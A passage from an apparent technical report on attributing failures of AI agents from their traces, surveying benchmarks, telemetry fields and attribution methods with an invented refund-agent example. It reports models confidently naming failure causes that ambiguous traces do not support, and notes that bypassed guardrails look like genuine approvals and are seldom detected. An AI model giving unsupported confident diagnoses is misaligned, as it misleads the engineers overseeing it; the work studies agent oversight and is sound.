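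The shop can reuse those labels to correct the failure rate month after month, even if the rate changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing them for a different model depends on this assumption, and Advani's results give a reason to doubt it. If a new prompt makes the refund agent's closing messages more confident, the judge may miss more of its mistakes. The corrected failure rate would then fall even if the agent had not improved, so the shop should label a fresh sample whenever it changes the agent, the judge or the criteria.

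## Whether a trace contains the cause

Suppose an engineer at the shop has found the kettle run, agrees that it went wrong, and now needs to find out why. According to the third premise, the recorded fields may fit several causes. If they do, spending more time with the trace won't identify the right one.

### Identifiability

The origin of a failure is identifiable from a record if no other origin could have produced the same record. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, a test of how well language models diagnose failures from traces, define an ambiguous pair of runs *a* and *b* by two conditions:

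record(*a*) = record(*b*), but origin(*a*) ≠ origin(*b*)

Here "record" means everything the reader gets to see. If two runs have the same record but different origins, a reader who relies on the record alone has no reason to answer differently for each, and any single answer is wrong for at least one of them. Across such pairs, the reader can expect to get at most half of the origins right.

Adding a field to a trace never makes an origin less identifiable, because records that already differed will still differ. It may, however, make the trace harder for a reader to follow.

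The trace of the kettle failure would look the same under two of the causes already suggested: an oldest-order rule in the unrecorded system prompt, or a guess by the model. Recording the prompt would let an investigator tell them apart.

More traces of the same kind can also help separate two possible causes, but only if the causes lead to different patterns across runs. If the prompt contains a rule to pick the older order, the agent should do so in nearly every run with two kettle orders, whereas guesses would presumably vary. But a model that always takes the first order on the list would produce the same pattern as the rule, because the tool lists the oldest order first.

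### A benchmark with known origins

Nobody knows the true origin of most real failures for certain. Zhu and Pu therefore generated 312 synthetic traces, 96 from clean runs and 216 with a planted fault. In each run, a chain of components for planning, retrieval, memory and so on has to update one record, which may be a ticket, a document or an order. The fault takes effect only after a delay:

1. The task calls for an update to record A. A registry lists symbolic references, such as aliases and version labels, and the record that each one points to.
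2. One component picks a reference that is valid but points to record B. This is the origin of the failure, but the component's immediate target is still correct, so nothing has visibly gone wrong.
3. Several ordinary steps follow.
4. A later step looks up the reference and gets record B.
5. A tool updates record B without an error.
6. A final check compares the expected result with the actual one and reports a mismatch.

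A refund agent would have this fault if an early step noted "the customer's first kettle order" and a later step turned that note into A-118.

The faulty runs come in 108 pairs. The two runs in each pair have the same task, wrong update and final error, and differ only in which component picked the wrong reference.

Five models read each trace in six views with different amounts of detail. Zhu and Pu scored detection by F1, which combines the share of failures that a model detects with the share of its reported failures that are real. Origin accuracy is the share of faulty runs in which the model identified the exact step where the fault began. The ranges below cover all five models.

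| View | Contents | Detection F1 | Origin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The whole trace, without the answers | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata | Step types, statuses, links between steps, tool names and arguments | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| OpenTelemetry-compatible | Generic fields for identity, tools, observations, status and links | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| OpenInference-compatible | The same fields as the OpenTelemetry view | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
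| Structural | Step types, statuses and links only | 82.7–100% | 0% |
| Content-redacted | All steps, with their content blanked out | 78.9–100% | at most 0.5% |

With the metadata view and the two views based on standards, at least 97.9% of the models' answers named step 5 in the list above, the wrong update, as the origin. The damage happened at that step, but an engineer who tried to repair the update tool would find nothing wrong with it.

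The detection scores are high largely because every faulty run ends with a failed check, so a model given the final status needs little other information to detect the fault. The kettle run has no such check, so the same fields would not show that it had failed.

### Which fields mattered

Zhu and Pu then sorted the contents of the traces into seven groups:

- *identity*: which component acted, and with which tool
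- *decision*: the reference that the component picked
- *provenance*: the registry and any retrieved documents
- *relations*: links between steps
- *tool and state detail*: inputs, outputs, tool arguments and results, and memory operations
- *verifier evidence*: the expected and actual values in the final check
- *terminal status*: statuses and error messages

They removed groups one at a time and also tried a few small combinations, using 144 of the faulty runs.

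| Groups in the record | Origin accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven | 40.3–100% |
| All except decision | 0% |
| All except provenance | 9.0–66.0% |
| All except relations | 56.2–100% |
| All except tool and state detail | 81.2–100% |
| All except verifier evidence | 39.6–99.3% |
| All except terminal status | 41.0–100% |
| Identity, decision, provenance and verifier evidence | 86.1–100% |
| Decision, provenance and verifier evidence | 5.6–61.8% |
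| Tool and state detail, verifier evidence and terminal status | 0% |

Removing decision content reduced accuracy to zero partly because of the experiment's design. The two runs in a pair differ only in where the wrong decision appears, so without decisions their traces are identical and accuracy cannot exceed 50%. The models scored zero because 98.1% of their answers named the step that looked up the reference, which was never the origin of the error. They evidently chose the first visible anomaly over any earlier step.

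This result cannot show that decisions are the most important thing to record in real systems, because Zhu and Pu chose to put the fault in the decisions. They repeated the test with a second kind of fault, in which a component accepts evidence that it should have reconciled first. On 25 faulty traces, one model located 92% of the origins with the full record and none without the decision content. But these traces also became identical once that content was removed.

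More surprisingly, four of the five models did as well or better without tool and state detail, and the weakest model, Qwen 3.7 Max, rose from 40.3% to at least 81.2%. Removing fields cannot add information, so the model must have been reading the full trace badly. This is a reason to show a reader fewer fields at a time, but the fields may still be worth storing. In the kettle run, for example, a delivery date could appear only in the tool results.

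### Naming a cause without evidence

A careful reader of an ambiguous trace should not name a single origin. Zhu and Pu tested whether models follow this rule, using 72 pairs with identical visible records. They told the models to report insufficient evidence when the record was not enough to identify the origin. Each pair came in a sparse version with few fields and a rich version with many.

On the sparse version, no model ever named a unique origin. The next table shows the share of unsupported answers on the rich version, first with the basic instruction and then with a prompt telling the model to rule out alternative origins before answering.

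| Model | Basic instruction | Rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

The rich traces were exactly as ambiguous as the sparse ones, yet all five models gave more unsupported answers on the rich ones, so the extra telemetry made diagnosis worse. A team that asks a model to explain a failure will probably get a definite explanation even if the trace doesn't support one, and a detailed trace makes that explanation look better supported.

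The stricter prompt also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer more of the cases that did have an identifiable origin, raising the share from 24.3% to 34.0%. For Claude Opus 5, that share rose only from 0% to 0.7%, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the prompt.

### Richer records of real failures

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 runs that failed without planted faults. The runs came from three agent systems working on research questions, web tasks and software repairs. Three experienced developers labelled the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, defined as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable.

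TraceElephant records the agents' outputs and the complete input to every step, including earlier messages and any context that the harness added. It also stores metadata about the whole run, such as the task, prompts, available tools and the system's code. Chen and colleagues removed parts of this record and asked an attribution agent, built on the 2024 model GPT-4o, to find the responsible component and the decisive step.

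| Record | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper's advertised 76% improvement is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. The agent found the decisive step in about 66 of the 220 runs, up from 37. This is the best evidence for more telemetry, because the failures are real and the gain is large.

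Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to what inputs show about a decision. If an agent makes a bad choice, a record of its outputs alone cannot show whether it reasoned badly from the right information or never received that information. Developers would need to change the agent if its reasoning was bad, but something upstream if the information was missing. The researchers also examined 184 cases in an older benchmark that records only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of them.

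The experiment only compares fuller and thinner records of the same 220 runs, so it supports recording more about each run but does not test whether recording more runs would help. For the refund shop, recording more about each run would mean adding the system prompt and the model's full input to each trace.

Even with the full record, the agent was wrong about the step 70% of the time, although Chen and colleagues had also given it the correct answer to the task or the test results. Without that information, a condition closer to live traffic, accuracy fell to 26.1%. Some of the errors may be in the labels, since the developers' first independent labels for the step agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

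Newer models do not seem to close the gap. When Zhu and Pu gave their five models 218 of the same traces, the models found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of them, compared with the 97.2% that two of the models reached on synthetic faults. The comparison with GPT-4o is not quite fair, because Zhu and Pu cut each long model request to 3,000 characters and may have removed some of the inputs that had helped GPT-4o. With all content redacted, every model's accuracy was zero, so content clearly mattered for real failures as well.

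### Faults in tools and guardrails

An agent can also fail because something around it breaks. *When Agentic Executions Fail* describes 250 runs with faults planted in tools, model calls, guardrails (checks that block forbidden requests) and messages between agents, plus 25 clean runs. The traces included inputs and outputs. The best of five models named the right component in 31% of the faulty runs and the right type of fault in 24.8%. Random guessing would get the type right about 9% of the time.

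Some of these errors occurred even though the trace view contained the evidence. When a fault forced an agent to repeat the same tool call, the view included a count of the repeats, but the best model listed a loop among its three most likely faults in only 2 of 25 cases.

A bypassed guardrail is harder to diagnose because the trace contains a "pass" verdict that looks just like a genuine approval. Only someone who knows the policy can tell that the request should have been blocked. The best model recognised 1 of 25 such cases. A longer trace would not help unless it included the policy.

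The study tried two ways of giving the models more. In one, they received the complete raw trace instead of a compact view with one line per step. The best model scored 21.6% on the raw traces and 24.8% on the compact ones, and the raw traces cost 8.6 times as much to process. (Its answers were unstable, and nearly half changed when the researchers repeated the test, though the overall score barely moved.)

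The other addition was a fault-free run of the same task for comparison. This raised one model's recognition rate for oversized tool responses by 55 percentage points, because the model could now see the normal size. It did not help with bypassed guardrails. A shop will seldom have a fault-free run of the same request, but a larger archive should contain more near matches, so recording more traces could help in this way.

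### What the standards record by default

Whether teams have the useful fields depends partly on the defaults of their tracing software. OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for naming and recording the details of model and tool calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sorts the fields by how strongly it asks for them:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Required, some only when they apply | Type of operation, model provider, requested model, conversation identifier, error type |
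| Recommended | Token counts, temperature setting, reason the model stopped, tool name |
| Opt-in | System instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions, tool arguments and results, retrieved documents |

Nearly everything that helped in the experiments above is opt-in. Under the conventions, tracing software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, but should let users turn this on. For example, Greptime (2026), a database vendor, shows that one line of code starts tracing for OpenAI's Python library, but capturing prompts and completions requires a separate setting.

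On the default settings, the kettle trace would lose its whole "Recorded content" column. An engineer would see only that the agent looked up some orders, issued a refund and sent a reply, all without an error. A run that correctly refunded A-164 would have the same steps and statuses, with perhaps slightly different timings and token counts. Without the content, the engineer couldn't detect the failure from the trace, let alone find its cause.

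Not every tool follows these defaults. The traces in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, which came from a product called Langfuse, included content. LangChain's finding that 62% of teams can inspect individual steps therefore does not show what those teams can see inside a step.

In Zhu and Pu's test, the views for both standards used the same deliberately narrow set of generic fields, so the accuracy of at most 0.5% reflects sparse settings rather than the limit of either standard. OpenTelemetry has optional fields for messages and tool results. OpenInference, a related set of conventions for AI applications, has fields for the input and output of each operation, according to prompts2process' *GenAI Semantic Conventions*. A team that filled in these fields could record the decisions that Zhu and Pu's views left out.

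These conventions may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a new repository for them, which had no official release as of 21 August 2026 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

### Reasons to leave content out

OpenTelemetry gives good reasons for the cautious default: storage costs, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. A refund conversation may contain a name, an address and a complaint about a broken gift, and an engineer watching for slow responses doesn't need to read any of it.

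For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing content separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the trace. An engineer with permission can then open the content of a failed run. This makes access safer, but somebody still has to pay for the storage and decide how long to keep the content.

Chen and colleagues also mention replacing sensitive values with hashes (scrambled codes that are always the same for the same input). Hashing can preserve some links that redaction destroys. If the order number in the agent's decision and the one in the refund have the same hash, both refer to the same order. Order numbers are easy to guess, so the hash would need a secret key.

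### Fields for a diagnostic trace

Agent logs commonly record inputs, outputs and timings. In their survey, Wang, Sun and colleagues found that logs less consistently record links between agents, an agent's stated reasoning, and the permissions behind an action.

The experiments suggest a list of fields for the refund agent:

| Field | What it could show in the kettle run |
|---|---|
| System prompt, or an exact version number for it | Whether a rule told the model to take the oldest order |
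| Full input to each model call, with tool definitions | Whether the model saw both orders, and whether it could know that the dates were order dates |
| Decision and any stated reason | That the model chose A-118, and whether it mentioned A-164 |
| Source of each identifier | That A-118 came from the order search and not from memory or another agent |
| Component, model and software version | Which part of the system made the choice |
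| Tool arguments and raw results | What the search asked for, and whether a delivery date came back |
| Links between steps and between agents | Which earlier step supplied the information |
| Final state | Which order the payment system actually refunded |

Even this record would not settle every dispute. It could show that the order tool returned no delivery date and that the model did not ask the customer, but the shop's definition of responsibility would determine whether the tool or the model was at fault.

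The shop can use Zhu and Pu's paired design to test its list of fields before a real failure occurs. In a test environment, engineers could produce the same wrong refund once with an oldest-order rule in the prompt and once without it. If a colleague who does not know which is which cannot tell the traces apart, the record lacks a field needed to identify the cause. Wang, Sun and colleagues propose the reverse test, withholding one type of record at a time to see which diagnoses get worse. Fields that make no difference are candidates for removal, though the test covers only the kinds of failure the shop thought to try.

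## Locating the decisive step from the record

Even if the refund shop records every field in that list, somebody still has to decide which component and which step were responsible when a run goes wrong. This is called failure attribution. The method that takes the least work is to read the trace, or have a language model read it, without running the agent again. The reader needs a rule for choosing the step, and the published benchmarks use different rules.

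### What counts as decisive

Who&When, the benchmark that *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced, defines the decisive step as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Take a run *r*, correct step *t*, keep everything before it and let everything after it happen afresh. Call the result *r*ₜ. Then:

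decisive step = the smallest *t* for which *Z*(*r*) = 1 and *Z*(*r*ₜ) = 0

Which step is decisive depends on what "correct" means. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) states the rule so that any replacement leading to success counts, even if the original step was reasonable. Read literally, this makes span 2 the decisive step in the kettle run, because the agent could have asked the customer for an order number instead of looking up the orders, even though looking them up was sensible. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) requires the step to be an error in its own right, which makes span 4 the decisive step.

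TraceElephant, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, instead uses the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component had the job of catching a mistake, the run was still recoverable until that component missed it. The two rules give different answers for this invented run, in which a team of agents has to find out when a museum opened:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Tells the searcher to find the year and the checker to verify it |
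| 2 | Searcher | Opens the museum's website, which does not give the year |
| 3 | Searcher | Reports 1987, an invented year |
| 4 | Writer | Drafts an answer with 1987 |
| 5 | Checker | Approves the draft without looking at the website |
| 6 | Writer | Sends the answer (the museum opened in 1978) |

Correcting either step 3 or step 5 would presumably have made the run succeed. Who&When's rule picks the earlier step, so step 3 is decisive and the searcher is responsible. TraceElephant's rule picks step 5, so the checker is responsible. If the team had no checker, both rules would pick step 3.

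Neither answer is wrong, and an engineer may well want to repair both agents. But a method that always found step 3 in such runs would score 100% under one rule and 0% under the other, so accuracies on the two benchmarks cannot be compared.

Another rule, used in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of reasoning in physics and mathematics, is to mark the first false step whether or not it affected the answer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, look for the first database change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right final state. In the kettle run this would be span 5, assuming the shop can't reverse a refund. Only 66 of the 596 customer-service failures they checked had such a step. In the rest, the agent stopped while the task was still possible, so Naagarajan and Streif labelled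 the point where it stopped.

### Three ways to read a trace

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Runs average 9 steps in the systems generated by an algorithm and 29 in those built by hand. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes a run, labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and they were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels.

The benchmark's creators tested three procedures for an LLM judge:

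- *All at once*: the judge reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step*: the judge reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive mistake has happened yet, stopping at the first yes.
- *Binary search*: the judge decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

"Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?" (2025) tested three ways of using a language model as a judge to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. The judge can read the whole trace at once, read it step by step until it finds the error, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining steps contains the error. For a trace of 64 steps, these methods take one, up to 64, and six calls to the judge, respectively. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. OpenAI's o1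 and DeepSeek's R1, two leading reasoning models of the time, were not accurate enough for practical use either.

Later tests give no clear winner among the three. The table shows how often each found the exact step.

| Procedure | Who&When, GLM-5.2 as judge (Deng and colleagues) | TraceElephant, GPT-4o as judge (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 16.7% |
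| Binary search | 31.5% | 12.9% |

The order is reversed. The judges differ, which may fully explain the reversal, but the definitions could also contribute. A judge reading the museum run step by step would probably stop at step 3, which is right under Who&When's rule and too early under TraceElephant's.

### Following an error back to its source

A mistake early in a run makes later steps look wrong too. In the museum run, the writer states a false year at step 4 only because the searcher supplied it. A judge that considers each step separately may therefore pick a resulting error as the decisive step, particularly if it is more conspicuous than the original mistake. Several methods from 2026 try to avoid this by working out which steps depend on which.

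Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, begin with an expectation of how the task should go. A language model writes it from the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the failed answer, without seeing the steps in between, so that the agents' own flawed reasoning can't influence it. FALAT then works as follows:

1. It summarises the trace at three levels of detail and flags steps that conflict with the expectation or with their own results.
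2. It labels how each flagged step relates to later ones. A later step may build on it, repeat it, ignore it, correct it or introduce a new error, or the flagged step may lead nowhere.
3. It drops steps whose effects never reached the final answer, and traces inherited errors back to where they began.
4. It keeps up to three candidates and asks whether fixing each one would have produced the right answer.
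5. It checks the steps next to the likeliest candidate.

The question in item 4 is the counterfactual from the definition, but a language model answers it by reading the record. On Who&When's shorter runs, FALAT found 46.0% of the decisive steps with MiniMax 2.5, while CHIEF, an earlier method that builds a causal graph, found 37.3%. On the longer runs, FALAT found 29.1% with DeepSeek V3.2, and CHIEF found 17.0%.

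DeFA, Deng and colleagues' method, maps dependencies across the whole trace before it looks for errors. Some links are mechanical, such as the one between a tool request and its result. A language model finds the others, where a later step uses something from an earlier one. DeFA then flags suspicious steps, follows their sources and effects along the links, and has the model choose the decisive step from those collected. For long traces, the model gets one segment in full and summaries of the rest.

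In one Who&When run, an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, a second agent compares two rankings at step 16, and the team reports five films in common at step 19. The correct count is six. The second agent left out *Demon Slayer*, which is in the table from step 12. DeFA links the three steps and correctly picks step 16 as the decisive step.

With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the decisive step in 52.7% of the 184 runs, and the best of seven rival methods found it in 43.5%. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but removed the links between them, accuracy fell to 40.2%, which is good evidence that the links help. The labelled step was among the candidates in 83.2% of runs, so most of DeFA's errors came from choosing the wrong candidate.

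The advantage nearly disappears if a near miss is good enough. DeFA came within three steps of the label in 71.7% of runs, and reading all at once did so in 68.5%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading all at once was ahead, at 72.8% to 69.0%. It needs one model call where DeFA averages almost nine. An engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway may not gain much from the more elaborate method. (Being within three steps is not very demanding on a nine-step run, though, since always naming the middle step would cover seven of the nine positions.)

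There is also some evidence that DeFA's diagnoses are useful. Deng and colleagues used DeFA in a system that rewrites an agent's instructions after studying its past runs. The agent's accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's original failure analysis. The experiment replaced the entire analysis, including the written explanations, so the gain may not come from better step labels.

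Traces from coding agents have a different problem, because tool output often makes up more than 70% of the text. TrajAudit folds this output away but leaves visible the parts most likely to matter, such as code changes and lines containing "fail". It makes a first guess from the test report, then has an agent investigate and unfold any output it needs. Wang, Xie and Huo tested it on RootSE, their set of 102 failed coding runs. It found the exact step in 10.8 percentage points more runs than the strongest rival when given a reference solution, and 21.6 points more without one. This fits Zhu and Pu's finding that models can diagnose a trimmed trace better than a full one, though TrajAudit's agent can still read the full trace.

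### Scores from inside a model

The methods above ask a model for an answer. Another approach uses a model's internal activity as it reads the trace. This model must be open so that researchers can inspect its activity, but the agent can run on a different model.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, SOAP, for teams that know which runs failed but not where. SOAP passes every step in a collection of failed runs through an open model and stores the model's internal representation of each step as a vector. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so the main directions in which these vectors vary mostly describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP gives a step a high suspicion score if its vector has only a small component along a chosen band of these directions.

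SOAP then passes suspicion backwards. If the model attended strongly to step 3 while reading steps 4 and 5, high scores for steps 4 and 5 also count against step 3:

final score = own score + γ × weighted average score of later steps

The weights measure how strongly the model attended to the earlier step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. SOAP selects the step with the highest final score.

With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found 47.6% of the decisive steps in Who&When's shorter runs and 34.5% in the longer ones, compared with 39.7% and 21.8% for the best prompting method using the same model. On one part of TraceElephant, however, SOAP was less accurate than the best prompting method with GPT-4o (23.2% versus 28.3%). Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues still used labelled runs to choose γ and other settings, so a team would need some step labels to do the same.

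The shop has far more successful runs than failed ones. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) proposes learning from the successful runs alone, then looking for the step where a failed run departs from their usual pattern. In Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' comparison, this method found only 16.7% and 10.1% of the decisive steps with Qwen3.5-9B.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested whether models that answer badly still contain the right information. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise the labelled steps. When prompted, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 found at most 14.3% of the steps in the shorter runs and 7.1% in the longer ones. The probes found 47.6% and 28.6%, respectively.

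To get some of this information into the model's answer, Zheng and colleagues identified parts of the model that concentrate on the labelled step and parts that strongly influence the answer. They then fed the step that the first group concentrated on most into the second group, a technique they call grafting. The same model's accuracy rose to 30.2% and 10.7%, well below that of the probes.

The probe results do not quite show that the model had identified the cause. The probes were trained on labelled steps, which the prompted model was not given, and may have picked up where such steps usually occur or how they are usually worded. Other benchmarks show that these regularities can be very strong.

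### Planted errors and easy guesses

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids expert labelling by planting the errors. It takes a successful run, replays it exactly up to some step, injects an error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, it keeps only the runs that then fail. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes, across 15 agent frameworks and 18 types of error.

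Scores on this benchmark are much higher than on Who&When. On 300 of its text runs, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time with GLM-5.2. Even reading the whole run at once found it 69.7% of the time, compared with 17.9% on Who&When. Clearer labels may account for some of the difference.

Planted errors can also be easy to recognise without understanding the run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a word-frequency classifier that scores each step without access to the task or any other step. It found the planted error in all 311 runs from one agent system and in 95.2% of the 3,276 runs from another. It could not have detected contradictions between steps, so it must have relied on the wording.

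In all but one of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, which was a second clue to the error's location. Xu and Gao trained two small open models on these labels, and both scored almost 100%. When they added plausible reasoning after the error, the scores fell by 31 to 99 points. A team that bought such a model for its benchmark score could not expect the same accuracy on runs where the reasoning continues past the error.

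GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points in the same test, so they evidently were not relying on where the reasoning stopped. But they had originally found only 59% and 57% of the errors.

On a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, GPT-4.1 and a word-frequency classifier each found 50.3% of the errors. The classifier found more of the planted errors (65.7% to 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 found more of the natural ones (54.5% to 20.0%). The overall tie is misleading for deployed systems because their failures are natural.

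Position can be a giveaway too. In the tests by Naagarajan and Streif, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, mainly because most labels marked the point where an agent gave up. On failures with a decisive step that a replay could confirm, the same rule did about as well as chance. They recommend reporting a method's gain over the best rule that ignores the content:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of always naming the first, middle or last step, whichever is best

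After this correction, the tested methods showed no gain on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

### How much of the error is in the labels

When a method disagrees with an expert's label, the expert may be wrong, or both answers may be defensible. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one.

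In and colleagues conclude that the low scores on earlier benchmarks come from insisting on one right answer, not from weakness in the models. They let models propose several steps and scored how well the resulting ranking matched the experts' votes, where 1 is perfect. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. That is much better than chance, but far enough from 1 that the model may still be misreading the runs. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, so they might agree more often if each had to choose one.

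Annotators asked to identify a single step may still disagree about which one it is. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether an answer was correct, but only 43.4% of the time on which step was the first false one. Their choices were within one step of each other 64.3% of the time.

If each uncertain label in Who&When was chosen at random from two defensible steps, a perfect reader would lose roughly 7.5 to 15 points, given that 15% to 30% of labels are uncertain. DeFA is 47 points short of a perfect score, so label uncertainty would account for between a sixth and a third of the shortfall.

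The annotators' 43.4% agreement suggests a larger share. If each annotator finds the true first error with probability *p* and they rarely make the same mistake, they will agree about *p*² of the time, so *p* is roughly 0.66. If Who&When's labels were also right only 66% of the time, a perfect reader would score 66%, and label errors would account for over two thirds of DeFA's shortfall. The annotators' study used different traces and a different rule, so the true share could be anywhere in this wide range.

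The methods also make mistakes of their own. In Who&When Pro, the planted step did change the outcome, yet DeFA missed a fifth of the labels in its sample. Accuracy is also lower on longer runs. DeFA's was only 17.2% on Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, though the labels may also be worse on long runs.

Clean labels are possible if many failures are excluded. The two annotators of RootSE agreed well on the decisive step (a kappa of 0.78). In 30 randomly chosen runs, they also corrected the labelled step and let the agent continue, and all 30 then succeeded. But Wang, Xie and Huo kept only failures with exactly one failing test, which removed 262 of 364 otherwise suitable runs. The removed runs probably include most of the failures with several causes, where attribution is most confusing.

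### Whether stronger models will be enough

One objection, which has considerable merit, is that these problems will disappear as models get better at reading traces. The table compares recent step accuracies on Who&When.

| Method | Model | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Direct prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
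| Direct prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| FALAT (Rafi and colleagues) | MiniMax 2.5; DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Linear probe (Zheng and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.6% | 28.6% |

When simply asked, GPT-5.6 Terra found about 47% of the decisive steps across both kinds of run, more than three times the 14.2% found in 2025. It did about as well as the specialised methods, though those used weaker models and might improve with stronger ones. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues imply test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so the differences between the three recent models in the table mean very little.

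Better models should continue to make fewer errors from overlooking evidence in a long trace. But when two experts chose different steps, a model cannot agree with both, and it cannot recover fields that nobody recorded, as explained in "Whether a trace contains the cause". Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, also point out that no reader labeling a finished transcript can distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

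Many repairs don't require knowing the exact step. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the longer runs, and knowing the agent is often enough to send the problem to the right team.

### Using attribution at the shop

The shop should first write down its rule for identifying the decisive step. If a checker misses the agent's mistake, the shop could record both the step where the mistake began and the step where the checker should have caught it, since either may need repair. Two staff members could then separately label the same 50 failed runs, which would show how often they agree and provide a test set of natural failures for any attribution tool.

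The tool's score should be compared with the score from guessing by position. Refund runs are short and similar, and the model usually chooses which order to refund at span 4. A tool that always named span 4 might be right 90% of the time without giving the engineers any new information. For this agent, an explanation of why the model chose the wrong order is more useful than the step number.

It also makes sense to ask for a short list of suspect steps with reasons, preferably from more than one model. When In and colleagues tested this on the longer runs, combining one answer from each of three models gave scores of up to 0.50, compared with 0.44 for sampling the best single model three times. Engineers can then test each suspect by correcting it and rerunning the agent.

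## Testing a suspected cause by running the agent again

A trace shows the order of events but not what would have happened if one of them had been different (the fourth premise). An error in a failed run may therefore not have caused the failure. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) used a language model to mark local mistakes, such as a failed tool call or an invented fact, in the runs of several multi-agent systems. The model found at least one mistake in 140 of 258 successful runs (54.3%). Evidently, agents recover from many of their mistakes, and some mistakes don't affect the outcome.

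### Re-running the kettle case

A counterfactual re-run repeats a run from a chosen step with one thing changed. For the earlier suspicion that the refund agent simply takes the first order on the list, the test would go like this:

1. Restore the state just before span 4, when the model had the customer's message and both orders but had not yet chosen.
2. Swap the two orders, so that A-164 comes first, and change nothing else.
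3. Let the agent continue, with a test payment system in place of the real one.
4. Check which kettle it refunds.
5. Do this several times, and equally often with the list in its original order.

If the agent tends to refund whichever order comes first, list position influences its choice. If it refunds A-118 whether or not that order comes first, the engineer should look for another cause, perhaps a rule in the system prompt.

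*When Failures Propagate* (2026) describes experiments that replace the evidence a question-answering agent has retrieved and then let the agent continue. The paper explains that editing the trace without letting the agent continue cannot show whether the agent would have passed the fault on or recovered from it.

Developers can also make such changes by hand. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger that pauses a coding agent at breakpoints and lets a developer edit a prompt or tool call before the run continues. Connecting it to each of three existing agents took about 40 edited lines. In a study with twelve participants, those using the debugger found bugs in an agent's code 60% of the time, compared with 17% for those using ordinary logs. Scores for understanding a run were almost the same (67% with the debugger and 64% with logs). The debugger also summarises messages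 and displays code changes, so the improvement in finding bugs may not be due to live editing.

### What to save

| Saved item | Use in the kettle re-run |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | A newer model might choose differently |
| System prompt, tool definitions and harness version | The agent needs the same instructions and the same code |
| Every model response | These bring the agent back to span 4 without asking the model again |
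| Every tool result | The order list has to look as it did before the refund |
| State of the environment | The test payment system needs the same orders and balances |
| Position of any random-number generator | Random events, such as simulated tool failures, have to recur |

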